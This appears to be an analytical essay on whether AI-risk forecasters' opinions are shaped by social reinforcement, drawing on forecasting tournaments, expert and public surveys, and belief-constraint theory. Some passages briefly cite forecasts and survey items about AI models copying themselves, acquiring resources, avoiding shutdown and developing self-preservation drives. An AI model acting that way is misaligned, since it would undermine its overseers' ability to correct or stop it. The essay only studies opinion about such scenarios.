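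The organisers recruited 11 "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 "concerned" participants (AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject). Everyone forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million.

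Over eight weeks, the participants debated on an online forum and met for video calls in pairs, with one person from each side. On the calls, each had to summarise the other's view. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when the forum became combative. The sceptics also read a set of background essays on AI risk and could question experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and the funder, Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on these activities, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

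At the end of the project, each side could state the other's arguments well, but they still disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which happened outside the project. The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth in percentage points and by about 8 percent in log-odds.

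### Which side was more clustered?

Rosenberg and colleagues listed all 22 forecasts in an appendix, so readers can calculate the spread within each group in several ways. The "middle seven" in the table are the forecasts left in each group after dropping the two highest and two lowest.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest | 0.0000001%–3% | 0.0001%–2% | 4%–65% | 2.4%–55% |
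| Full range, percentage points | 3.0 | 2.0 | 61 | 52.6 |
| Full range, log-odds | 17.2 | 9.9 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Middle seven, percentage points | 0.45 | 0.98 | 25 | 20 |
| Middle seven, log-odds | 2.3 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The sceptics' estimates span 3 percentage points and the concerned group's span 61, so the sceptics appear to agree more closely. In log-odds, however, the sceptics' range is more than four times as wide as the concerned group's. The most worried sceptic's odds were about 31 million times those of the least worried sceptic, while the same ratio in the concerned group was about 45.

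The lowest figure, 0.0000001 percent, is one in a billion. The sceptic who entered it later said it was a typo, and that the original entry had been one in ten million and should have been one in a million. That doesn't match the table, where Rosenberg and colleagues list a figure a hundred times smaller than one in ten million. The typo doesn't explain the result in any case, because another sceptic entered 0.000001 percent, or one in a hundred million, on purpose. If the first sceptic's entry is changed to one in a million, the sceptics' starting range is still 14.9 in log-odds.

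The result depends heavily on those two sceptics. Without them, the other nine range from 0.05 to 3 percent, a spread of 4.1 in log-odds, hardly wider than the concerned group's 3.8. It's also unclear how much the tiny figures mean. Each extra zero after the decimal point adds 2.3 to the distance, and the sceptic who started at one in a hundred million admitted to "endlessly arguing with myself over the appropriate number of zeroes" and to choosing with very little logic.

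A third sceptic had worked through a chain of separate questions about AI risk and arrived at about a hundredth of the figure they had entered on the platform. They entered the higher figure partly because they disliked forecasting 0 percent. A factor of a hundred is 4.6 in log-odds, so this person's two answers were further apart than those of the most and least worried members of the concerned group. Log-odds avoid the bias of percentage points but magnify differences that the forecasters themselves thought nearly arbitrary.

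The middle seven are probably the safest comparison. Among them, the sceptics are somewhat more spread out than the concerned in log-odds but much less spread out in percentage points. With so few people, I would not put much weight on the difference between 2.3 and 1.6.

 The comparison also can't be stretched to optimists and pessimists in general, because the organisers chose people for their forecasts.

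The researchers invited sceptics who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1 percent in the earlier tournament, and concerned people whom they expected to put existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Two sceptics started above 1 percent on the new question, and three concerned participants started at 10 percent or lower, but the cut-offs still restricted the range of estimates in both groups. The sceptics' intended range was one percentage point wide and the concerned group's was ninety, so the sceptics were almost certain to look more clustered in percentage points. The selection also excluded most of the people who might have given estimates between the two groups, so the gap isn't evidence that opinion naturally falls into two camps.

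### Two months in the same group

The final forecasts are more direct evidence about influence, because each participant had by then spent weeks with ten like-minded people. If participants were conforming to their own side, the forecasts within each group should have moved closer together. The middle of the concerned group's forecasts narrowed slightly on both scales, but the middle of the sceptical group's widened on both. The sceptical group's full range still narrowed, because its two lowest forecasters raised their figures to one in a million.

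Some people did respond to the crowd. One sceptic, citing "wisdom of the crowds", doubled a very low forecast to only 0.02 percent because most other people's were higher. This informational influence was open and fairly sensible. Nothing in the sceptics' forecasts looks like the convergence of the Zurich students once they could see one another's answers. But the participants had already thought about AI risk for months in the tournament or for years at work, so any conforming may have happened before the project began.

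The concerned group agreed more than the sceptics about which future events would change their minds. All of its members said they would worry less if, for instance, the United States adopted a particular set of AI policies, or if someone found a solution to the alignment problem that most careful people accepted. The sceptics more often said that an event would not change their view. This contrast could reflect a shared way of thinking among the concerned, many of whom the same funder's staff had recommended. It could also arise because a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million has little room to worry less.

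On other questions, the concerned participants disagreed even about whether an event would raise or lower the risk. Six thought that economic growth above 15 percent in a year would make catastrophe less likely, and five thought more likely. A participant with the alias Vincent put the risk at 60 percent if such growth happened and 13.9 percent if it didn't, because an AI that could transform the economy would probably also be capable of destroying the world. Stella put it at 1 percent with the growth and 19.8 percent without, having noticed that the question counted only production by AI under human control, so the growth would show that people had learned to control it. If the participants had picked up their worried outlook from one another, we might expect them to share more of the reasoning behind it.

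The gap between the sceptics and the concerned group also depended on the question. Two questions drew such similar answers that, on their own, they would have made the groups hard to tell apart. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90 percent that AI would surpass human thinking in over 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 percent. For a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low well-being and the loss of half the population, the sceptics gave 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent.

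### Round numbers

Three sceptics initially estimated exactly 0.1 percent, and three concerned participants estimated exactly 30 percent at the end. People round their estimates, so participants with similar beliefs can give identical answers without repeating a figure they had heard.

Suppose that 15 people who have never met hold different beliefs, one at each whole percentage from 3 to 17. If they all round to the nearest multiple of 5, five of them say 5 percent, five say 10 and five say 15. A reader who sees only the answers finds three clusters, even though the beliefs were evenly spread.

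The two trios behave much as this suggests. The three sceptics who started at 0.1 percent ended at 0.2, 0.12 and 0.02 percent, a tenfold difference, so their first answers probably hid some disagreement. Of the three concerned participants who ended at 30 percent, two had been there all along and the other had come down from 60, partly because of growing public attention to AI risk. Software can add to the problem, as one sceptic noticed when the project's platform displayed a forecast of 1.5 percent as 2.

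An answer of 50 percent is especially hard to interpret. One person may give it after weighing strong evidence on both sides, and another because she has no idea. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong it is against, which would distinguish these two people. People clustered at 50 percent might have nothing in common except that they use the number to mean "don't know".

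A survey could check for rounding by asking half its respondents for a percentage and the other half for a chance in the form "1 in N". Percentage answers will cluster at 5 and 10, while the others may cluster at 1 in 20, 1 in 50 and 1 in 100. A cluster that appears at the same probability under both wordings is more likely to reflect respondents' beliefs rather than rounding, although a famous figure could also produce one.

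### What safety communities have said in surveys

Surveys of the safety communities have found a wide spread of opinion for years. In 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) reports that respondents disagreed considerably about which kind of catastrophe was most likely, and that most were very unsure of their own answers. Respondents estimated the probability of each scenario on the assumption that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, so they could have agreed about P(doom) while disagreeing about how the catastrophe would happen, or the reverse.

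In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20 and 30 percent. The means were about ten percentage points higher, which suggests that a minority gave very high figures. The questions set no time limit and included outcomes in which nobody died.

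In a later survey, about 60 self-selected people in the field estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 percent, but answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50. The standard deviation was 24 percentage points, compared with about 29 if people had picked numbers between 0 and 100 at random. A second, smaller cluster of answers lay at 50 percent and above, though some of these may have been rounded or meant "don't know". Some respondents also pointed out that humanity could permanently lose control without a catastrophe, so part of the spread may come from different readings of the question.

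The wide spread of estimates makes it hard to say that this community has a party line on the number, but it is only weak evidence against social reinforcement. The same few writers could have pushed all the members' estimates upwards and still left them far apart, if the members began far apart or trusted those writers to different degrees. Comparing the community with the optimist camps would also require a survey that asked the optimists the same question, because the wording matters so much. In the 2022 tournament, changing the event from catastrophe to extinction cut the experts' median to a quarter of its value and the superforecasters' to less than a fifth.

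### The expert panel

The most useful current source is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a wave in which all three groups estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population, both from any source and directly from AI. Since everyone answered the same questions, a researcher could compare the spread of estimates within each group without worrying about differences in wording. The question about catastrophes from any source would also serve as a check, because a group whose estimates cluster on both questions probably shares a forecasting method rather than a party line on AI. The panel doesn't sort its members into accelerationists and safety researchers, so it can't by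 itself show which camp's estimates are more alike.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, offer a benchmark for how much agreement to expect. They split the variation in the experts' forecasts into two parts. If forecaster $i$ has a best guess $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ around it, then the total variance is

$$\underbrace{\overline{\sigma_i^2}}_{\text{uncertainty within each person}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mu_i)}_{\text{disagreement between people}}$$

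Across all the questions, disagreement between people and each person's own uncertainty each made up roughly half of the total. If the members of some camp all expected AGI around 2035, but each admitted it could easily come in 2028 or 2060, disagreement would be a small fraction of the total, perhaps a tenth. That would be more suspicious than a tight cluster among confident people, because people that unsure would normally have different best guesses, though they might all have taken their guess from the same good report.

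The panel can also show how opinions change. Panellists rated how important AI will be compared with past technologies, on a scale that includes "technology of the decade" and "technology of the century". Among experts who answered both the first wave and the eighth, in 2026, the share who thought "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38 to 53 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters at first favoured "technology of the decade", but by the eighth wave they also most often chose "technology of the century".

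Both groups came to favour the same answer. Shared evidence seems to explain this at least as well as influence does. The institute publishes its results, so panellists may have noticed what the others thought. But AI systems also improved a great deal between the two waves, and 74 percent of participants changed their answer by no more than a point.

One of the panel's questions is poorly suited to measuring conformity. It asks for the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which that would happen (the experts' median is 2050). Panellists have to predict each other's opinions to answer, so paying attention to those opinions is part of the task.

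### A test for herding

All these measures share the weakness that nobody knows how widely a group's estimates would have spread without influence. The economists Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati avoided this problem in *Who herds?* (2006) by comparing financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings with the actual earnings.

Suppose forecasters predict the longest task an AI model will be able to complete at the end of the year, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The average forecast is 20 hours, and everyone can see it. Priya's own best guess, after taking everything into account, is 40 hours, meaning she thinks the true figure is as likely to be above 40 as below. If she says 40, her forecast should be too high about half the time. If she says 30 to avoid standing out, it will be too high less than half the time, because she has moved it from her best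 guess towards the average. Likewise, if a forecaster's best guess is below the average and she raises her forecast towards the average, her forecast will be too low less than half the time.

To run the test, a researcher collects many such forecasts and notes whether each was above or below the average, or consensus, that its author could see. When the outcomes arrive, the researcher works out how often the high forecasts were too high and how often the low ones were too low, and averages the two proportions. With $F$ for the forecast, $C$ for the consensus and $E$ for the outcome,

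$$S=\tfrac12\left[P(F>E\mid F>C)+P(F<E\mid F<C)\right]$$

A value of $S$ near one half means forecasters reported their best guesses. A lower value means they herded, and a higher value means they exaggerated their differences from the consensus. For example, if 40 percent of the high forecasts were too high and 36 percent of the low ones were too low, $S$ would be 0.38, which indicates herding.

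Learning from other people doesn't in itself lower $S$. If Priya adjusts her best guess because she thinks the others know something, and gives them the right amount of weight, her forecast will still be too high half the time. Only giving the consensus too much weight lowers $S$, and that is close to the definition of social reinforcement used here. A low $S$ doesn't show why people do this, though. They might fear ridicule, count the same source three times or be too modest about their own information.

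Averaging the two proportions protects the test against surprises that affect everyone. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. If we treat the two medians as forecasts, the later one was above their average and too high, and the earlier one was below their average but not too low, so $S = \tfrac12(1+0) = \tfrac12$. Both groups underestimated the pace of AI, but this isn't evidence for or against herding by either group.

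Bernhardt and colleagues applied the test to financial analysts, whom many people had accused of herding, and found that the analysts tended to exaggerate their differences from the consensus. A group's forecasts can therefore be close together even when its members are trying to stand out.

Researchers could apply the same test to AI forecasts that resolve soon, such as the predictions of end-of-year AI time horizons in LEAP's 2026 wave. One question would not be enough, since a single surprise affects every forecast of it, but a few dozen fairly unrelated questions might be. Researchers would also need to know which camp each forecaster belonged to and what each could see of the others' forecasts at the time.

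Yes-or-no questions need a different version of the test. A forecast of 20 percent is too high if the event doesn't happen and too low if it does, so counting errors in each direction is uninformative. The researcher can instead check how often events occur when forecasters depart from the consensus. Suppose the consensus is 10 percent on each of 50 unrelated questions and one forecaster says 20 percent every time. If 20 percent is her real belief and she is well calibrated, about 10 of the events should happen. If about 15 do, her information probably pointed to 30 percent and she gave it too little weight.

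Neither version works for extinction, because it is a single event with a deadline of 2100, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. The years before 2100 won't provide much evidence either. A 20 percent risk spread evenly over 77 years is about 0.3 percent a year, so a year without extinction is almost as likely on the concerned group's median forecast as on the sceptics'.

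Participants in the adversarial collaboration forecast 36 possible cruxes that resolve by about 2030, such as whether evaluators will conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Several of these overlap, and 22 people is a small sample, but the results could show whether either group leaned too far towards its own consensus on near-term events. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much success on the 2030 questions should increase trust in a group's forecast for 2100. The same doubt applies to herding, since a forecaster who thinks independently about next year's models, knowing the results will soon come in, may be less independent about extinction because she will never be proved right or wrong about it.

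## Correlations between logically unrelated beliefs

Clustered estimates concern one question at a time, but people may also hold their views on several AI questions as a package. This suspicion is stronger when the questions seem unrelated. For example, if people's P(doom) predicts whether they think software can suffer, they might have picked up both views from the same friends instead of reasoning their way to them. To find out, a researcher has to decide which questions really are unrelated and then measure how often the answers go together.

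### What ties beliefs together

The political scientist Converse introduced the idea of constraint in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964). He argued that logic, psychology and social life can each produce constraint, and that social life matters most.

Some beliefs are logically connected. It is inconsistent to want the government to spend more, tax less and improve its budget balance, or to put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 20 percent and the chance of extinction from any cause by then at 10 percent. But people notice such conflicts only if they consider the beliefs together. Converse reported that Americans who favoured more welfare services tended to be keener on cutting taxes.

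Psychological constraint comes from a general outlook that makes separate beliefs feel as if they follow from one another. A belief in the survival of the fittest, for instance, can link opinions about welfare, business and war. Outsiders are often surprised by what an outlook includes and leaves out. The Shakers, a celibate sect, had withdrawn from worldly society like the Amish, but they prized labour-saving inventions and built an early washing machine. A visitor who knew the Amish might have expected the Shakers to dislike machines.

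Social constraint has two forms. People in similar positions often have similar interests and information, so junior priests may back a reform that their superiors resist. Beliefs also spread in packages, when a few people work out a set of positions that seems coherent and others learn the whole set. Converse thought that people who shared a general outlook would agree more about its details if they learned them this way than if each worked them out alone.

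Someone can therefore learn "what goes with what" without learning why. Converse expected most Americans to know that Communists were atheists, but he would have been surprised if more than a quarter had even tried to explain the connection. An AI survey could similarly ask people who fear extinction and oppose the open release of models how one view supports the other. Someone who has no idea probably learned the two together. A good answer would be weaker evidence of independent thought, because people can pick up the standard explanation from the same place as the views themselves.

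### Joshi's argument

The philosopher Joshi (2020), in *What are the chances you’re right about everything?*, argued that people who hold a complete political package should trust it less. His examples are nine issues in American politics, including abortion, gun control, carbon taxes and the minimum wage. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The issues are independent, so a position on one doesn't commit anyone to a position on another.
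2. Many people's answers nevertheless fall into one of two opposed clusters.
3. A partisan who accepts everything in her own cluster must think that her side is reliably right about the disputed issues.
4. She must then think that the other side is reliably wrong about them.
5. No realistic way of forming beliefs seems likely to lead people to the wrong answer on one unrelated question after another.
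6. It is therefore more plausible that neither side has a monopoly on the truth, and that something other than a fair reading of the evidence produced both clusters.

Being reliably wrong is much stranger than being ignorant. If physicists and laypeople took a hard physics test, the physicists' answers would cluster around the truth, but the laypeople's would be scattered. Someone guessing on nine yes-or-no questions would get them all wrong about once in 512 attempts, so if a whole crowd did, there would need to be an explanation other than guessing.

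The argument applies only to beliefs that are logically independent, because a single mistake can lead to many wrong answers on related questions. Joshi imagines an engineer who plans a moon landing with the wrong figure for lunar gravity and gets the whole trajectory wrong. Similarly, a person who wrongly believed that current methods could never produce AGI might misjudge timelines, regulation and the risk of a takeover. Joshi accepts that clustering raises no special problem if a single principle underlies all the disputed positions, so he exempts libertarians and Marxists from his argument.

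Joshi's conclusion also covers more than conformity. He thinks the two political sides probably see different information, and one of his possible explanations is a one-sided selection of evidence, like the alarming papers colleagues share with each other.

### The reply from opinion leaders

Hedden objects in *The Rational Partisan* that a side can be wrong about every disputed issue without being drawn to falsehood in general. American liberals and conservatives agree about slavery, seat belts and many other matters, which people stop thinking of as political because hardly anyone argues about them. The AI camps also have some common ground of this kind, such as their answers in the adversarial collaboration about how capable AI would become by 2100.

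Hedden also offers a model in which belonging to a cluster is evidence that one's beliefs are true. Some people think independently, and each has a better than even chance of answering any question correctly. The rest each pick an opinion leader and copy all of that person's answers. Suppose 1,000 independent thinkers answer three yes-or-no questions and are right 60 percent of the time. On average, 216 of them get everything right, and they are the largest group with identical answers. Each of the three combinations with one mistake is given by 144 people, each combination with two mistakes by 96, and 64 people get everything wrong.

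A second large cluster can then form only around a leader who made mistakes. If there are two clusters in Hedden's model, one would normally consist of independent thinkers who are right and the other of followers who are wrong. Anyone who is right about everything almost certainly belongs to a cluster, so being in one should make you more confident in your beliefs.

This reply still implies that the members of one of two opposed clusters conformed by copying somebody. An outsider who doesn't already know the right answers can't tell which cluster that is, though the number of near misses around each cluster's most popular combination might help. Independent thinkers leave many (144 people next to 216 in the example), whereas perfect copying leaves none. But Converse expected even keen consumers of a package of beliefs to drop one or add another, so real followers would leave some near misses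 too.

The model also requires everybody to do better than chance. If most people had read the same misleading reports about AI and were right only 40 percent of the time, the independent thinkers would cluster around the wrong answers. Nobody knows how well people do on questions about future AI systems, so neither camp can safely infer from its size that it is right.

### Are the AI questions independent?

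Hedden points out that Joshi's test for independence is too lenient. Supporting public health care doesn't commit anyone to supporting public education, but the two are plainly related. He suggests calling two claims independent if learning that one is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged:

$$P(A \mid B) = P(A)$$

The probabilities should rest only on evidence about the claims themselves, not about who believes them. Many of the AI questions that people suspect form a package fail this test, or pass it only under one interpretation.

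The logical connection between short timelines and hard alignment depends on what "hard" means. If it means that researchers are unlikely to solve alignment before AGI arrives, short timelines make the problem harder by leaving less time. If it means that alignment would be difficult however long people had, the connection is much weaker and could go in either direction. For example, AGI in three years would probably come from something like today's language models, which might reassure one researcher because they learn from human writing and alarm another because nobody fully understands how they work. A survey could separate the two meanings by asking whether researchers would succeed if they had fifty years. A strong correlation between short timelines and pessimism on that question would be more suggestive of conformity.

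Beliefs about AGI timelines and alignment difficulty don't form two opposed clusters either. Many safety researchers expect AGI soon and think alignment is hard. Accelerationists often expect it soon but think alignment is manageable, while sceptics of current methods expect a long wait. If the safety researchers are right about both questions, an accelerationist is wrong about only one, which is little evidence of being systematically drawn to falsehood. Joshi says the pressure on partisans increases with the number of unrelated issues and the distance between the clusters. Two questions are too few to create much pressure, and safety researchers and accelerationists often agree about one of them.

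Support for open release has a clearer connection with the belief that extinction risk is low, because someone who thinks extinction very unlikely has one fewer reason to keep models closed. But that person could still want to keep models away from fraudsters, and someone who fears extinction could support open release so that outside researchers can inspect the models.

Joshi similarly argues that people who agree that helping the poorest matters most can still disagree about raising the minimum wage, since economists dispute whether it helps them. People who agree that preventing extinction comes first can likewise disagree about open models, depending on whether they think openness helps attackers or defenders more. If nearly everyone in a worried group takes the same view on that question, their agreement needs more explanation than their shared support for slower development. There may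 be a good explanation, such as a persuasive study of misuse that all of them have read. Without one, it looks more like they have learned which beliefs usually go together.

### Measuring a package

The simplest measure of constraint is the average correlation between pairs of beliefs, ignoring whether each correlation is positive or negative. The sign depends on the wording, since replacing "AI is dangerous" with "AI is safe" reverses the sign of its correlation with a third belief but not the strength. Converse used a similar average to compare candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a sample of the electorate. On domestic issues, the average coefficient was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public. Between domestic and foreign issues, it was 0.25 and 0.11.

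The candidates may have scored higher because they had thought more about the subject, not because they conformed more. People who think about a subject a lot have more chances to notice contradictions. Converse describes an experiment in which students answered a long questionnaire with a few logically connected statements scattered through it. When they answered it again a week later, their answers were more consistent, although nobody had mentioned the connections. A safety researcher who works on AI all day should therefore show more constraint than a member of the public, even without any influence from colleagues. A fair test would compare her with optimists who have thought about AI just as much.

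The average absolute correlation also depends on the number of people surveyed. If two beliefs are unrelated, chance alone will produce an average of about 0.08 in samples of 111 people and about 0.34 in samples of seven, so a small group's beliefs can look tightly constrained when they aren't.

Another measure is the share of variation that falls on the *first component*, the weighted sum of people's answers that captures as much of their differences as possible. In American politics this is roughly a person's position from left to right. If a researcher scores $k$ items so that they all point the same way, and every pair has the same correlation $\bar{r}$, the share is

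$$\frac{1+(k-1)\bar{r}}{k}$$

Joshi cites a survey by Cullen in which 406 online workers answered his nine political questions. The first component accounted for 44.2 percent of the variation, compared with the 11 percent expected if the answers were unrelated. By the formula, 44.2 percent corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.37. Joshi gives some of the individual correlations, including 0.44 between views on the minimum wage and on policing. For comparison, the correlation between height and weight among male students is around 0.4.

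Both measures reduce a package to one number, so they don't show how its beliefs are connected. *Belief Network Analysis* (Boutyline and Vaisey, 2017) treats each belief as a point in a network and each correlation as a line between two points, then uses the network to identify the belief that links the others. Boutyline and Vaisey applied this method to an American election survey from 2000 and found political identity at the centre, where an earlier theory had put views about raising children. Beliefs were more tightly connected in some of the 44 demographic groups they compared than in others, but the centre was similar across groups.

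A network of AI beliefs would be useful for the same reason. If the central belief were a crux, such as whether people will be able to control autonomous agents, the set of beliefs would look more like the result of reasoning. If it were a label such as "e/acc" or "effective altruist", social learning would be more plausible, though people may also choose a label because it sums up what they already think.

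### Correlations that exist only between camps

Suppose that a researcher surveys equal numbers of optimists and pessimists on two questions. Inside each camp, the answers to the two questions are unrelated. But on both questions the camps' averages lie two standard deviations apart, measuring the standard deviation inside a camp. If each camp's variance is 1, the averages lie one unit either side of the overall mean, which adds 1 to the variance of each item and 1 to their covariance. When the researcher pools the camps, the correlation is

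$$r = \frac{0+1}{1+1} = 0.5$$

With nine items like this, the first component would account for 56 percent of the variation, more than in Cullen's political survey, even though no belief predicts any other within either camp. The correlation also depends on whom the researcher recruits. If pessimists made up a tenth of the sample rather than half, the same camps would produce a correlation of about 0.26.

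Researchers should report the correlations within each camp as well as the pooled ones. If people expect catastrophe because they have short timelines, then within the safety communities, those with the shortest timelines should tend to have the highest P(doom). If the correlation appears only in the pooled data, that reasoning probably doesn't explain it. People may have learned both beliefs from their camp, or chosen the camp because they already held both.

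A correlation inside a camp may be weak just because its members barely differ. If every member expects AGI within five years, their timelines can't predict much about their other beliefs. Even in a more varied camp, some of the differences will come from rounding and careless answers, which would make a real correlation look weaker.

### Holding a common cause fixed

A correlation inside a camp can still come from temperament rather than from logic or other people's influence. Suppose that support for open models and low P(doom) have a correlation of 0.4, and that distrust of central authority has a correlation of 0.6 with each. A *partial correlation* estimates how strongly the two views would go together among people with the same level of distrust:

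$$\frac{0.4-0.6\times0.6}{1-0.6^2}=\frac{0.04}{0.64}\approx0.06$$

Distrust would account for nearly the whole link, but the analysis would show this only if distrust were measured well. If a short questionnaire measured it badly, so that its correlation with each view fell to 0.5, the partial correlation would be 0.20. A critic might attribute that remaining correlation to social reinforcement when it came from the poor questionnaire.

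The opposite mistake is also easy to make. Someone may have learned to distrust authority from other accelerationists, along with her views on open models and extinction. Controlling for distrust would then remove the influence that the researcher was looking for. The safest approach is to measure the attitude before people join a group, as in the panel studies described earlier.

### Field's survey of AI experts

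*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the most relevant survey of people who work on AI. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) took part. Field had used a language model to extract the main objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with researchers, and turned the nine most common into statements. Participants rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

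| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
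| People can always turn off a badly behaved AI | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field concluded that experts hold one of two worldviews. Experts who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to believe that future systems will lack goals, that people can turn them off, and that others overstate the risks. They also want AGI sooner. Experts who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and want researchers to take catastrophe seriously. This second group also knew more AI safety terms, which suggests greater exposure to the field's literature.

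Field drew a network that linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. At that threshold, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Probably few of the links arose by chance, but Field included only the items with the strongest correlations, which were five of the nine statements and people's preferred timing for AGI. A reader who saw only the diagram would overestimate how strongly the whole set of beliefs is correlated.

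The five statements are also logically related. A tool without goals has no reason to resist being turned off, while an agent with a drive for self-preservation does. Anyone who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated has less reason to want researchers to worry about them. So the network shows constraint, but most of it is what we would expect from these logical relationships.

The network also connects statements rather than people. If experts were spread evenly along a single scale from relaxed to worried, answers to the three reassuring statements would correlate positively with one another, as would answers to the two worrying ones. The diagram would then show two groups of statements even though most experts stood somewhere in between. To show that experts fall into two groups, Field would have to classify their full sets of answers.

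The best evidence that these beliefs don't all form a single package comes from responses to the statement that some AIs may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. Field reports that these responses had little correlation with the other beliefs. This is a little surprising, because someone who expects AIs to have their own goals has a reason to think they might have interests too. Opinion on self-preservation also differed little between the camps, with safety researchers averaging only about a third of a point above everyone else. People in industry were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

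Support for moral patienthood may still be part of the safety communities' package of beliefs. Field writes that this support was similar across the groups, but the safety researchers' average was a point higher than the academics'. Because safety researchers were such a small part of the sample, this gap would contribute only about 0.1 to the pooled correlation with thinking that the risks are overstated. That correlation could therefore be close to zero even if the groups disagreed.

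It is hard to tell how few safety researchers the sample includes. Field puts them at 9.3 percent, which would be about ten people out of 111. But all nine of their averages are multiples of one seventh, so the averages probably come from seven people (only 87 respondents reached the last third of the survey). Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship as Field. Seven people, mostly from one programme, can't represent the safety communities and are too few for useful correlations within the group.

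Field also tried to change people's minds. Each participant read one of four short texts about AI, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and then rated the statements again. Their answers hardly changed, and the four texts had similar effects. Field thought this supported the idea of robust worldviews, but a few minutes' reading may have been too little to have much effect. The results would have been more revealing if the texts had changed one belief, because Converse's idea of constraint includes whether a change in one belief leads to changes in others. For example, people who came to doubt that they could turn off a misbehaving AI might also change their minds about catastrophe.

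### Packages among the public

Latent class analysis does classify people. It assumes that each person belongs to one of several hidden types and that answers to different questions are unrelated within each type. Type membership must therefore explain all the correlations, as camp membership did in the two-camp example. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) applied this method to an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 American adults. Six of the nine questions asked how concerned people were about matters such as job losses, impersonation and the misuse of personal information. The other three covered trust in AI, regulation, and whether people were more excited or concerned, and none of the nine asked about extinction or timelines.

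Rafe and colleagues settled on four types. "Concerned Pragmatists", who were mostly "very concerned", made up 42.8 percent of the public. Another 29.1 percent were in "Extreme Alarm", and 17.5 percent were "Moderate Skeptics", who tended to say they were "somewhat concerned". The remaining 10.6 percent were "AI Ambivalent", the group that trusted AI most.

The results don't show that America has exactly four AI camps. The usual statistical criterion kept improving up to seven types, the most that Rafe and colleagues tried. They chose four partly because the improvements were getting smaller, and because a fifth type would have left one group with only 1.5 percent of the sample. Answers also remained correlated within the types for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions, which Rafe and colleagues attribute to questions that share a response format. The types mostly look like successive levels on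 a single scale of worry, but they don't follow that order on every question. The Moderate Skeptics, for example, were the most doubtful that AI drives better than people.

More surprisingly, people who worried more about AI also worried more about traffic. Those in Extreme Alarm rated speeding, drunk driving and other local hazards as more serious than any other type did. The differences were small, at most about a quarter of a point on a three-point scale, but whether AI will take jobs has no logical bearing on whether the neighbours drive too fast. An AI camp is unlikely to have taught people to link the two. Rafe and colleagues suggest that a general worldview shapes how people see many kinds of risk. A simpler explanation is that some respondents may choose the strongest answer to every question. Either would make logically unrelated beliefs correlate without social reinforcement.

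These attitudes were also only weakly related to political party. Republicans had slightly higher odds than Democrats of being in the Extreme Alarm group rather than the Concerned Pragmatists, but so did people who called themselves more liberal. Demographic and political characteristics together explained little about who belonged to which type.

Evidence from other countries also suggests that broad outlooks are only loosely connected to opinions about AI. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 national samples. It sorted them into eleven profiles by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. Across profiles, the share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged only from 49.1 to 62.2 percent, so people with similar values often disagreed about it. The best single predictor was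 general optimism about science and technology. Secular reasoning was associated with a favourable view of AI in one profile and, less certainly, with an unfavourable view in another, which is hard to explain if logic determines how the two beliefs are related.

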